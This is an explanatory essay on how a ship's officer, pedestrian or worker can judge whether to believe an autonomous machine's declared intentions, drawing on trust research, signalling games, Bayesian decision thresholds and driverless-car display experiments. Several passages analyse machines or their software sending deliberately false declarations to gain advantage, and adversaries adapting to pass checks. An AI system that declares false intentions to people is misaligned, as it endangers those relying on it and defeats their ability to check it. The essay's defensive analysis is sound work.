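# Deciding whether to believe an autonomous machine's declared intentions

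## What a machine can declare, and what well-placed trust means

Robots, driverless cars, autonomous ships and software agents tell the people around them what they are and what they will do next. A declared intention is whatever a machine communicates about its next action, by light, text, speech, radio or data message. Someone must then decide whether to believe it, usually before the machine acts and without seeing the system that produced the declaration. Psychologists and engineers have studied this decision mostly as a matter of trust, first with autopilots and factory controllers, later with robots and cars. Seafarers know the decision from practice because ships have long announced themselves to each other by radio.

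Suppose an officer is on watch on a cargo ship at night, and her radar shows a vessel crossing from the port side. She receives a text message under a name she does not know. The sender claims to be a crewless ship that has detected her ship and will pass behind it. If this is true, she should hold course and speed, because turning now could interfere with the other ship's manoeuvre, but if it is false, holding course may lead to a collision.

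Such encounters are still rare because few ships sail without a crew, though more and more are in trials, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, meaning ships that can operate to some degree without human action. The code applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, but it is not yet mandatory. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The code also covers remotely operated ships and ships with people aboard, according to the NUS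 Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. So an officer who knows that a ship is crewless still needs to know whether software or a person ashore composed its message.

### Four claims in one message

To act on the single statement "I will pass astern of you", the officer has to accept claims about who the sender is, where it is, what state it is in and what it will do.

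Identity covers both the ship and whoever runs it. A message on an open channel could come from any of the echoes on the officer's radar, or from none of them. Position is easier to check, because her radar measures it independently of the sender. The claim about state is mostly implicit: that the steering works, that the sensors really have found her ship, and that the system composing messages is also the one in control. Hardly any of this is visible from outside. The intention concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so no instrument can confirm it until the other ship begins to turn. From then on, the officer can compare the explicit signal (a message sent in order to inform) with a movement cue (information that a machine's motion gives away).

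Whether the officer can rely on one of these claims depends partly on the others. If the message comes from a different vessel some miles off and "you" is somebody else, every word of it may be true and the officer may still have a collision. On the other hand, a ship sailing under a false name may fully intend to pass astern. If one claim turns out to be false, the officer has reason to check the others more carefully, but they may still be true.

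She can compare part of the message with AIS, the Automatic Identification System, a radio broadcast in which ships report their own identity, position, course and speed. According to IMO's *Guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne automatic identification systems (AIS)*, the international convention on safety at sea requires it on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Many small craft therefore need not carry it. Some of the data come from the ship's instruments, while the crew enter others by hand, including destination, expected arrival and draught (how deep the ship sits in the water). Because the hand-entered fields are untidy, all 27 EU member states and several shipping bodies proposed new guidance in *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational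 use of shipborne automatic identification systems* (2026). Under the text in HKSOA's *MSC submission on AIS data standardisation* (2026), crews would pick these entries from lists. IMO has also introduced a successor technology, the VHF Data Exchange System, as an alternative to AIS, according to the *Brief* (2026) from ABS, the American classification society. Most important for the officer, AIS is a second declaration by the same sender. Someone can falsify it, and its routine position reports have no field for "I will pass astern".

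### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

Whether the officer holds course is a question of reliance, which is distinct from her trust in the sender. The usual source for this distinction is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier writers had used the word to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or even the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguished these meanings with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine says or does.

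People often don't act in line with their trust. The officer may trust the message and turn anyway because her captain's standing orders demand it, or distrust it and hold course because shoals leave her no room. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns with AI systems. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it. Participants in one cross-cultural preprint said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally on the advice of either. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what an officer will do on the bridge.

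A person can also trust a machine too much or too little. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trusting a machine more than it warrants. Lee and See call trusting it less than it warrants distrust. Later writers, such as Kalluri (2026) in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, call this undertrust, which seems the better word because people can rightly distrust a bad machine.

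Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the behaviour, as opposed to the attitude. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it. They trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers balance false alarms against missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is. A bridge crew that has had repeated needless warnings from crewless ships may well ignore a warning of real danger.

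Good calibration on average is not enough, though. Suppose that most crewless ships on a route do what they declare and a few do not. An officer who gives every declaration the same fairly high credence, in line with the fleet's record, is well calibrated, but she will hold course for the unreliable ships as readily as for the reliable ones. A colleague who is too suspicious overall may still do better in the encounters that matter, if he grows more suspicious when a ship's track and its message disagree. She lacks his discrimination, the ability to rely on true declarations and reject false ones case by case.

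The remedies differ too. Telling the first officer that crewless ships are less reliable than she supposed will lower her trust in all of them, including the majority whose declarations are true. She needs something she can observe that differs between true and false declarations.

Lee and See have no exact equivalent of discrimination, but two of their terms are close. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, people trust very different machines about equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An officer whose trust is specific might accept a ship's report of its identity but doubt its report of its steering, or believe the ship in clear weather and hesitate when rain degrades its sensors. Both terms concern how capable a machine is. Judging a declaration takes one more step, because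 a very capable ship can still send a false message.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Lee and See take three grounds of trust from research on organisations. Ability is skill and competence at the task. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts, and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes honesty in it. Benevolence is how far the other party's motives match those of the trusting person. For automation, Lee and See translate these into performance (what the system does), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why it was built). In the crossing, the officer would want to know whether ships of this type have passed astern cleanly before, whether the software keeps to the collision rules and transmits the plan it is actually following, and what the owner wants from the voyage.

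Unlike ability, the other two raise a philosophical problem, because it is unclear whether a machine has principles or motives. Everett and colleagues cite several philosophers who hold that trust proper requires good will or a response to commitments. In their view machines have neither, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Lee and See take the middle position that automation lacks intentionality but embodies its designers' intentions.

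People are divided, and not very consistent, on whether words like "truthful" apply to robots. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, gave 78 people a story about a guide robot that takes a detour into an unrelated room, spins in circles, and later beckons a visitor away from a lit exit sign during a fire alarm. Respondents rated the robot on one of several trust questionnaires and could mark any item as not applicable to robots in general. The 21 who received items about sincerity and ethics marked 34.3% of them not applicable on average, compared with 6.7% for the 21 who received items about capability and reliability. Nine people (42.8%) marked "truthful" not applicable, too few for the exact percentage to deserve much weight. The second study, with a humanoid robot playing a game, is more telling. The rate of "not applicable" answers changed,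 even for items that people had ruled out for all robots, so respondents were not reporting a settled theory of what robots are.

The sincerity items came from a questionnaire whose makers have since revised it. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into groups of their own choosing. Five groups emerged, two concerned with performance (reliable, competent) and three with morality (ethical, transparent, benevolent). When people rate an actual agent, the five usually merge into two, performance and morality. Even this coarser division matters here, because a ship can score well on performance while its moral trustworthiness remains unknown.

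One way to resolve the dispute is to ask whom the user is morally trusting. *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds a third party to the usual pair of user and robot. This is the deployer, the person or organisation that the user holds responsible for putting the robot there. On this account, a robot that apologises or professes good will is indirectly asking the user to trust the deployer. The paper compares the robot to a puppet, which an audience can respond to as a character while knowing that someone else controls it. The paper doesn't test the model experimentally, but the model would explain how people can deny that robots are benevolent and still warm to a robot that acts as if it were.

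This reading seems the most useful for declared intentions. The officer can ask who chose the rules by which the ship sends messages, and what that party gains if she believes them, without deciding whether a ship can be honest. However, a deployer's good faith does not guarantee that the machine's messages can be trusted, and software that has learned its behaviour may send messages that nobody behind it chose.

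### How a declaration comes to be false

A machine can make a false declaration without lying, and the difference affects what the officer should make of the next one. *Communicative Robot Signals* (Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) classifies robot signals by five properties. One is genuineness, meaning whether a signal is honest or deceptive, which is judged from the robot's own perspective and the information it has, regardless of the facts. By this test, a receptionist robot that points a visitor down the wrong corridor because its map is out of date gives an honest signal. Applied to the crossing, the test separates four cases.

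| Why the declaration is false | What happens in the crossing | How the message compares with the sender's own information |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The ship has misjudged the officer's speed, and its planned track leads across her bow | It agrees |
| Malfunction or change of plan | The rudder jams, or a fishing boat appears and the ship takes another track | It agreed when the message went out |
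| Falsified signal | A third party transmits under the ship's name, or feeds false satellite positions to its receiver | The ship sent no such message, or it reports a false position in good faith |
| Deception | The operator or the software means to cross ahead, and sends the message so that the officer will hold course | It contradicts the message |

The third row covers two kinds of spoofing. The officer learns nothing about the ship from a message that someone else sends under its name. But if someone has corrupted the ship's satellite positions, the sender is still honest, and its stated intentions may still be worth considering.

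Malfunctions fit the scheme less neatly. A fault in the signalling equipment can leave a ship transmitting "passing astern" after its planner has dropped the idea. The message then contradicts the ship's plan, although nobody chose to mislead. Holthaus and colleagues, who built their typology for non-verbal signals, would apparently have to call this deceptive. They use the word broadly enough to include a robot that displays emotion, because the display implies a capacity to feel, and perhaps one that signals attention while it is temporarily unable to interact. A narrower definition, in which deception is a signal chosen to produce a false belief, is more useful to the officer. The two cases can look identical from the bridge for some time, but a stuck transmitter needs repair and its owner would want to know about it, whereas a deceiver has a reason to send another false message, perhaps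 a more convincing one.

### Teammate, stranger, adversary

How much each of these possibilities deserves attention depends on the relation between the person and the machine.

When the machine is a teammate, such as a robot that works beside the same warehouse crew every day, people know who deployed it and have a record of its past declarations. Deliberate deception is unlikely, and the main risks are error and malfunction. But people do not always wait for a record before trusting a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high faith in its purpose and only later came to judge its predictability. This reversed the order one might expect, in which trust begins with observed reliability and grows into something like faith. Introducing a robot to its teammates can therefore lead them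 to overtrust it before it has done any work.

A stranger met in traffic has no such record. Trust in it has to come from its category and the rules that govern that category, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. Lee and See warn that this kind of trust is fragile because it depends on normal conditions and can collapse when a situation departs from them. The officer has even less basis for it, because the code for autonomous ships is voluntary and she cannot tell whether this ship follows it. But like her, nearly all owners want to avoid a collision, so a stranger's declaration is more likely to be mistaken than deliberately false.

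That presumption fails with a possible adversary, such as a smuggler's vessel or a hostile navy's drone. Ability counts against such a sender, because a competent adversary can time a false message well, and a run of true declarations may only be meant to win trust for a later false one. The officer infers whether a ship is a stranger or an adversary largely from the identity the sender claims, so she needs evidence for that claim from a source the sender does not control.

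## How much a declaration proves, and how much proof a decision needs

Before she holds course, the officer needs to know roughly how likely the ship is to pass astern, and how likely that has to be for holding course to be the right decision. The first depends on her evidence, and the second depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. All figures for her crossing from here on are invented for illustration.

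### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose the officer believes that 95% of ships in this position pass astern, which is odds of 19 to 1. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising those odds when evidence comes in. In the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

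The last part is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains that "likelihood", as a technical term, measures how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, not how probable the hypothesis is.

The officer then receives the text message. If 80% of the ships that will pass astern send such a message, and 80% of those that won't send it too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. The message gives her no evidence about whether the sender is honest. If the figures were 60% and 20%, the same message would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise the odds to 57 to 1, or about 98%.

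Game theorists build this dependence on the sender into their models. In the basic model, described in *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a sender with private information (the sender's "type") chooses a signal, and a receiver then acts. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule, where the likelihoods are how often each type would choose that signal. The receiver learns nothing if every type sends the same signal and learns the type exactly if each sends a different one, with many cases in between. To judge the message, the officer has to ask what a ship that meant to cross ahead would have sent. She has no good answer yet, so she cautiously takes the likelihood ratio to be 1 and gives the declaration the same 95% that she gave the manoeuvre before she read it.

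### When the sender has reason to tell the truth

A text message takes almost no effort to send, binds nobody and comes without proof. Economists call this cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, disagree with economists who have dismissed it as worthless, because the listener's response matters to the speaker, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts them both.

In their first example, a firm must give a new employee either a demanding or an undemanding job. The undemanding job would bore an able employee, and a less able one would struggle in the demanding job, so the employee wants the same match as the firm and has no reason to lie about her ability. They then suppose that the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor performance, so she wants that job whatever her ability. Every employee would then claim high ability, so the claim carries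 no information.

Machines will often fall between these extremes, because their owners share some interests with the people around them but not others. For example, a warehouse robot might need an aisle to itself for anything up to ten minutes, with every length equally likely, and announce how long it needs (these numbers are also invented). A worker wants to keep away for exactly as long as the robot needs. The firm wants fast deliveries, so it has set the software to aim for a wait one minute longer. For both the worker and the firm, a wait longer than they want is as bad as one that is too short by the same amount.

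An exact announcement cannot stay credible here. If workers believed it, the software could get the wait it is set to seek by adding a minute, and if they learned to subtract that minute, it could do so by adding two. A vague announcement can stay credible. If the robot announces only "under three minutes" or "over three minutes", workers might wait for the midpoint of each range, which is one and a half minutes or six and a half. When the robot needs exactly three minutes, its software is set to seek a wait of four. Both responses miss that by two and a half minutes, so neither message has an advantage. If the robot needs less time, "under three" brings the wait closer to the software's target, and if it needs more, "over three" does. With these numbers, no finer set of messages would stay credible, and if the software were set to seek an extra two and a half minutes or more, no announcement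 would carry any information.

This is a small case of a general result in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In that paper's model, the sender in effect reports only the range that the private information falls in, and messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.) A machine's vague declaration therefore need not be evasive. A very exact claim from a sender with somewhat different interests probably deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

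Even when the sender and receiver share interests, the receiver has to know what the signal means. Sobel points out that cheap-talk games always have an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, might as well send noise. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd between people with a common language, who start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This argument works for a text message in English, but much less well for an unfamiliar pattern of lights on a car, which may have no usual meaning to a pedestrian.

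### Claims worth keeping once someone believes them

Someone who declares an intention, unlike someone who reports private information, can still change what will happen. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. If two friends want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is heading for, her message passes both tests.

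A driverless car's external display uses lights, symbols or text to show people outside what the car will do. When it shows "I am yielding", pedestrians can usually believe it. If a pedestrian believes the message and steps out, the car's operator has every reason to want the car to stop. An operator whose car was about to drive on would not want the pedestrian to believe it was yielding. "I will not stop" is more doubtful. A car that would brake for anyone in its path saves time if pedestrians believe it won't, so an operator could gain from showing this message whatever the car is programmed to do. The pedestrian should usually wait anyway, because someone who waits loses only a few seconds if the message is false.

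The economist Robert Aumann objected that a self-committing message may still convey no information. In his example, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by doing the same. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to believe the message, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Since both kinds of hunter would send it, Aumann concluded that it conveys no information. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes the resulting dispute between Farrell, who had argued that listeners should believe a self-committing statement, and Aumann, who required it to be self-signalling as well.

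A merchant ship that meant to cross ahead would hardly want the officer to believe "I will pass astern" and hold course, because the two ships could collide. A small fast craft with the same plan might want this, if it could easily clear the bow of the officer's ship as long as that ship stayed predictable. So the message is self-signalling from the merchant ship but not from the fast craft, and the officer may not know which kind of vessel sent it.

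Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection on students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of a pair wrote down which option they intended to play, the other read the note, and then both chose. In several versions of the stag hunt, senders who announced the cooperative option chose it 94% of the time. Without messages, 35% of all choices were cooperative. When senders had to choose before they wrote the note, and everyone knew it, the share who had done what they announced fell to 57% and varied greatly between groups. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, that share was 10%.

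Charness's counts give a rough likelihood ratio for the announcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders had announced cooperation before 7 of their 9 cooperative choices (78%) and 64 of their 81 defections (79%), a ratio of almost exactly 1. In the stag hunts with the note first, they had done so before 296 of 300 cooperative choices and 19 of 30 defections, a ratio of only about 1.6. These ratios are crude because the counts are small and the same players took part repeatedly. The notes in the stag hunts seem to have worked mainly by making far more people cooperate, and only slightly by helping receivers identify defectors. A receiver who believed every note in those games would have been well calibrated but poor at telling cooperators from defectors.

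Other evidence is more favorable to Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found agreements fragile when players strictly prefer that their opponent make a particular choice. Charness reports that players in their version of the stag hunt announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it 42% of the time. When he ran a game with the same payoffs in Barcelona, players cooperated 90% of the time. He offers several possible explanations, including that both players sent messages simultaneously in the earlier experiment, whereas only one player sent a message in his.

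That difference could matter at sea. Farrell and Rabin compare simultaneous announcements to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way, and they suggest that a rigid convention may work better than talk when nobody knows who is in charge of the exchange. The collision rules are such a convention, and a declaration that departs from them should need stronger proof. The effect of choosing before speaking is harder to apply to machines. Software may fix its route and then describe it, or it may treat an announcement as a constraint on later planning. Experiments on students cannot show how much this matters for machines, but an officer would have reason to care which design was used.

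### Signals a liar would not pay for

When interests conflict, the cost of a signal can provide evidence. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gives an example with two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education doesn't affect productivity in the example, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

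Meeting an education requirement of y\* raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y\*, so she stays away if y\* is greater than 1. It costs a more productive worker y\*/2, so she goes ahead if y\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 would cost the more productive workers more without giving the employer any extra information, which also matters when designing proofs of good faith for machines.

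This works because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, all workers facing the same wages would buy the same amount and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, an expensive certified transmitter on a ship is no evidence of honesty if an honest and a dishonest owner would pay the same for it and gain as much from it. An early, large turn towards the stern of the officer's ship is better evidence, because a ship that was going that way anyway loses little by turning, while a craft set to cut ahead would give up the advantage of doing so.

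Spence was writing about senders who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation, and he notes that signalling costs take the place of reputation. An unknown ship that the officer will meet once can't build a reputation with him either, but the operator of a large fleet of cars can, because people will meet its cars repeatedly.

The law can also penalise false signals. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between two older families of theory, one in which lying carries no penalty and one in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Fines or the loss of a licence would place a machine's declarations between these two extremes, provided the authorities can find the sender.

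In the strongest case, the sender can supply proof. Sobel's example is a pianist with a piano at hand, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she demonstrates, but not that she plays no better, since she may be holding back. Similarly, a ship can prove that it is able to make 20 knots, but not that it is unable to. When proof is easy to supply and lying is impossible, silence also becomes informative. The sender with the best news discloses it, which gives the sender with the next best news a reason to disclose it, and so on. However, Sobel's version of this argument requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news.

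Applied to a teammate, a car and an unknown ship, the tests give rather different results.

| Declaration | Do the interests match? | Is the claim worth keeping once someone believes it? | What would a false claim cost the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot: "I need this aisle for two minutes" | Mostly, since one firm pays for the delays of both robot and worker | Usually, unless a more urgent order comes in | Little at first, but supervisors can compare announced and actual times |
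| Driverless car: "I am yielding" | Yes on avoiding a collision, less so on who should wait | Yes, once a pedestrian is in the road | Injury claims, and perhaps the operator's licence |
| Unknown ship: "I will pass astern" | Probably on avoiding a collision, unknown otherwise | Yes for most merchant ships, perhaps not for a fast craft | Little, if nobody can trace the message |

Incentives affect only whether a sender means what it transmits, but the officer's remaining 5% of doubt covers mistakes and malfunctions as well as lies.

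### When to rely

Whether 95% is enough depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the declaration is true. Let C1 be the cost of believing a falsehood, and C2 the cost of needless doubt, meaning what the officer loses if she slows or turns away from a ship that would have passed astern as promised. If she relies on the message, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If she doubts it, her expected cost is p × C2. Relying is cheaper when

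(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which is the same as p > C1/(C1 + C2).

Suppose C1 is 100 units and C2 is 2. The threshold is then 100/102, or about 98%, so the officer should not hold course with a 95% belief. The comparison is quicker in odds, because the threshold is C1 to C2, or 50 to 1, and her odds are 19 to 1. To hold course, she needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least about 2.6.

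The same 95% would be enough in the warehouse. If the worker loses five minutes by walking into an aisle that is still busy, and one minute by waiting needlessly, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. A pedestrian needs far more confidence to step in front of a car that signals it is yielding. If an injury is ten thousand times worse than a short wait, she should be at least 99.99% confident before stepping out. Hardly any display could justify that much confidence without some sign that the car is slowing, so she can be right to wait even if she trusts the display.

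C1 is how much worse off the officer is if she relies on a false message than if she doubts it, so it is less than the full harm of a collision if she would still have time to get clear. C2, the corresponding loss from doubting a true message, depends on whether she has a safe way to doubt it. If turning early might bring her into the path of the other ship, C2 could be 20 units instead of 2. The threshold would then fall to 83%, and she should hold course at once.

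### What a check is worth

Before deciding, the officer can spend a few minutes checking the ship's track on her own radar. Suppose that this check agrees with 95% of true declarations and with 10% of false ones. Over 10,000 encounters like hers, the results would be:

| | Declaration true | Declaration false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check agrees | 9,025 | 50 | 99.4% |
| Check disagrees | 475 | 450 | 51% |

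Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/10, or 9.5, and raises her odds that the declaration is true from 19 to 1 to about 180 to 1. Disagreement has a ratio of 5/90, or 1/18, and lowers them to just over 1 to 1. Her decision therefore depends on the check. She holds course if it agrees, because the odds are then above her threshold, and turns away if it disagrees, even though the declaration is still slightly more likely to be true than false.

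The check's value is the loss it prevents. If she doubted all 10,000 declarations, she would lose 2 units on each of the 9,500 true ones, an average of 1.9 per encounter. If she relied on all of them, she would lose an average of 5. If she follows the check, she loses 100 units on each of the 50 false declarations she accepts and 2 on each of the 475 true ones she rejects, an average of about 0.6. That is about 1.3 units less per encounter than doubting everything, her best policy without the check. A perfect check would reduce her average loss by 1.9.

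A check is useless if the officer would do the same thing whatever it showed. With these numbers, agreement cannot lift her over the 98% threshold if she starts below 84%, and disagreement cannot bring her under it if she starts above 99.9%. The check is most valuable when she starts right at the threshold, where it is worth nearly 1.7 units before accounting for delay. Checking takes time, during which the ships get closer. If the delay reduces the check's value by half a unit, checking is worthwhile only if she starts between about 88% and 99.3%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two such limits for a physician who must withhold treatment, order a test first, or treat at once. The limits depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

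### Where the model strains

The officer may have little idea what numbers to put into this calculation. There is no long record of what crewless ships do after sending such messages, and it isn't obvious which record would count. Ships in general, crewless ships, and ships with unfamiliar names that send unprompted texts may all send true messages at different rates. If she starts from 80% instead of 95%, agreement from the radar raises her confidence only to 97.4%, and she should still turn away. She can work backwards from the decision instead of settling on an exact figure. The check would guide her in the same way at 90% as at 95%, so she only has to judge whether the true figure is above 84%. If she can't judge even that, she has good reason to keep clear.

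It is also uncertain how reliable the check is, especially on false declarations, which are rare and therefore hard to study. In the example, a fairly rough estimate is enough, because starting from 95%, agreement would justify holding course as long as the check passed fewer than about 36% of false declarations.

Several checks that agree can also mislead her. If a second check were as good as the first and independent of it, two agreements would raise her confidence to about 99.94%. But suppose the second check is the ship's AIS track, and both the text and the AIS broadcast rely on the same faulty satellite receiver. The fault that made the text false could also make the AIS track agree with it. She needs to know how often the second check agrees with false declarations that have already passed the first. If it agrees with 60% of them, the second agreement has a likelihood ratio of only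 about 1.6. If it agrees with them as often as with true declarations, she learns nothing new from it. Sobel describes models in which a recipient can learn the whole truth by comparing reports from two informed senders, if neither is too biased. Those models don't apply here, because a ship's text message and its AIS broadcast come from a single sender.

The most serious difficulty is that opponents adapt. A signal's likelihood ratio depends on who chooses to send it, and the senders can change once people start to rely on the signal. If officers regularly hold course whenever a particular check agrees, smugglers have a reason to learn how to pass it. As the share of false declarations that pass climbs from 10% towards 36%, the check loses its value, but the officer's old records still make it look excellent. Spence's employers can revise their beliefs because they learn how productive workers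 are after hiring them, whereas the officer may not discover that a declaration was false until it has done damage.

Against such an opponent, she should give more weight to evidence that the sender cannot easily alter. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can change with some effort or expense, from indices, such as age, which a person cannot change at will. A ship's crew or software can change its transmitted name in seconds, but not the length of its hull. Its movement falls between the two, since a ship can fake a turn towards her stern only by actually turning, at least for a while.

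## Comparing a machine's signal with its movement

Movement is hard to fake, but it helps only people who are watching it. Messages and lights are quicker to read, and people who have repeatedly seen a light signal correctly may stop looking at anything else. In the most direct tests of this, researchers place a pedestrian at the edge of a simulated street and send a driverless car towards them. The car has an external display, called an external human–machine interface (eHMI), that lights up when the car is about to yield. After several trials with accurate displays, the researchers run a failure trial, in which the display conflicts with the car's behaviour. The pedestrian's response shows how much they were relying on the display.

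### When the display lights and the car drives on

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 students and university employees each make 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator in Leeds. A car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h towards a single-lane road. In each block of twelve crossings, it yielded eight times and drove on four times. A pulsing white light band lit in six of the eight yielding trials and stayed dark whenever the car drove on. For half the participants, the band lit one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after. The researchers explained in the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that if the band was dark, the car might or might not yield.

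Crossings 37 and 50 were failure trials. The band lit when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h. Before crossing 37, each participant had seen the band light 18 times, not counting practice, and the car had yielded every time.

At the first failure, 19 of the 53 participants in the analysis (36%, though the abstract gives 35%) were on the road as the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the lane, where the car hit them. In the twelve earlier trials in which the car drove on with its band dark, the paper reports only four people on the road as it passed. The participants evidently knew how to wait for a car that wasn't slowing down, but about a third failed to wait once the band was lit.

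The researchers excluded the other seven participants, five from the late-display group and two from the early one, because they had been on the road or already across it in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car drove on. The researchers thought this unrealistic, since people in real traffic try to avoid being hit. The exclusion seems reasonable for measuring reliance on a display, because someone who steps in front of most cars isn't responding to the display. It also means the 36% comes from people who were otherwise fairly careful. The statistical tests gave much the same results when all 60 participants were included.

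Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early display to be more dangerous, because people who follow it get used to acting before the car slows. But the groups hardly differed at the first failure, when 10 of 28 people in the early group and 9 of 25 in the late group were on the road. At the second failure, nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with five people in the late group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tentatively suggest that the early group had learned to wait a little and check that the car was slowing. But both groups entered the road later after the first failure, so a new experiment is needed to test this explanation.

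The distance at which the band lit also complicates the comparison. The speeds and braking distances in the paper imply that the band normally lit when the car was about 46 or 56 m away for the early group, and about 21 or 31 m away for the late group. In the failure trials it lit at 38 m for everyone, later than the early group was used to and earlier than the late group was. The failures therefore did not cleanly test either habit.

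How unreasonable the 19 people were is also debatable. The researchers had told them what the light meant, so they were partly trusting the researchers. But 18 true displays are weaker evidence than they may seem. A display that was false one time in ten would still be true 18 times in a row about 15% of the time. Over the whole session, 24 of the 26 lit displays were true, or 92%, which is far below the confidence a person needs before stepping in front of a moving car.

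### What a pedestrian can see in 2.8 seconds

A car travelling at 48 km/h reaches a pedestrian 38 m away in 2.8 seconds. The yielding cars in Leeds braked at 2.24 or 2.99 m/s², so one second of braking reduced their speed by only 8 to 11 km/h. The table compares a car that drives on with one that starts braking 38 m away, just hard enough to stop 3 m short of the pedestrian.

| Time after the display lights | Car that drives on | Car that yields |
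|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 38 m away, 48 km/h | 38 m away, 48 km/h |
| 1 s | 25 m away, 48 km/h | 26 m away, 39 km/h |
| 2 s | 11 m away, 48 km/h | 16 m away, 30 km/h |
| 2.8 s | reaches the pedestrian | 10 m away, 22 km/h |

After one second, the two cars' positions differ by little more than a metre. A pedestrian who sees the car nearly head-on has to judge the difference mainly from how fast its front appears to grow. After two seconds the difference is much clearer, but the car that isn't yielding is less than a second away.

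The recorded walking paths fit this timing. Almost everyone had stopped at the edge of the road by the time the band lit. Some then walked out, and those who noticed that the car wasn't stopping began to step back nearly two seconds after the band lit. Crossing the lane takes three seconds at an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 m/s, so someone who sets off the moment the band lights will be well into the lane before the car's movement can clearly confirm or contradict the display.

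If the display lights a second before the car brakes, pedestrians must wait even longer after the signal to see the car slow. Participants entered the road earlier when the display was lit, and earliest when it lit before the car braked. Saving time is one of the main attractions of an external display, but designers face a difficult trade-off because much of the saving comes from pedestrians acting on the display before they can check it against the car's movement. Pedestrians who wait for the car to slow lose part of that saving, but only about two seconds.

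### Waiting for a car that has stopped

An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict the Leeds result. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people wearing virtual reality headsets each encounter a car twelve times. A green walking figure on the front of the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth encounter. Some saw the green figure on a car that drove on, others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped, and all nine waited.

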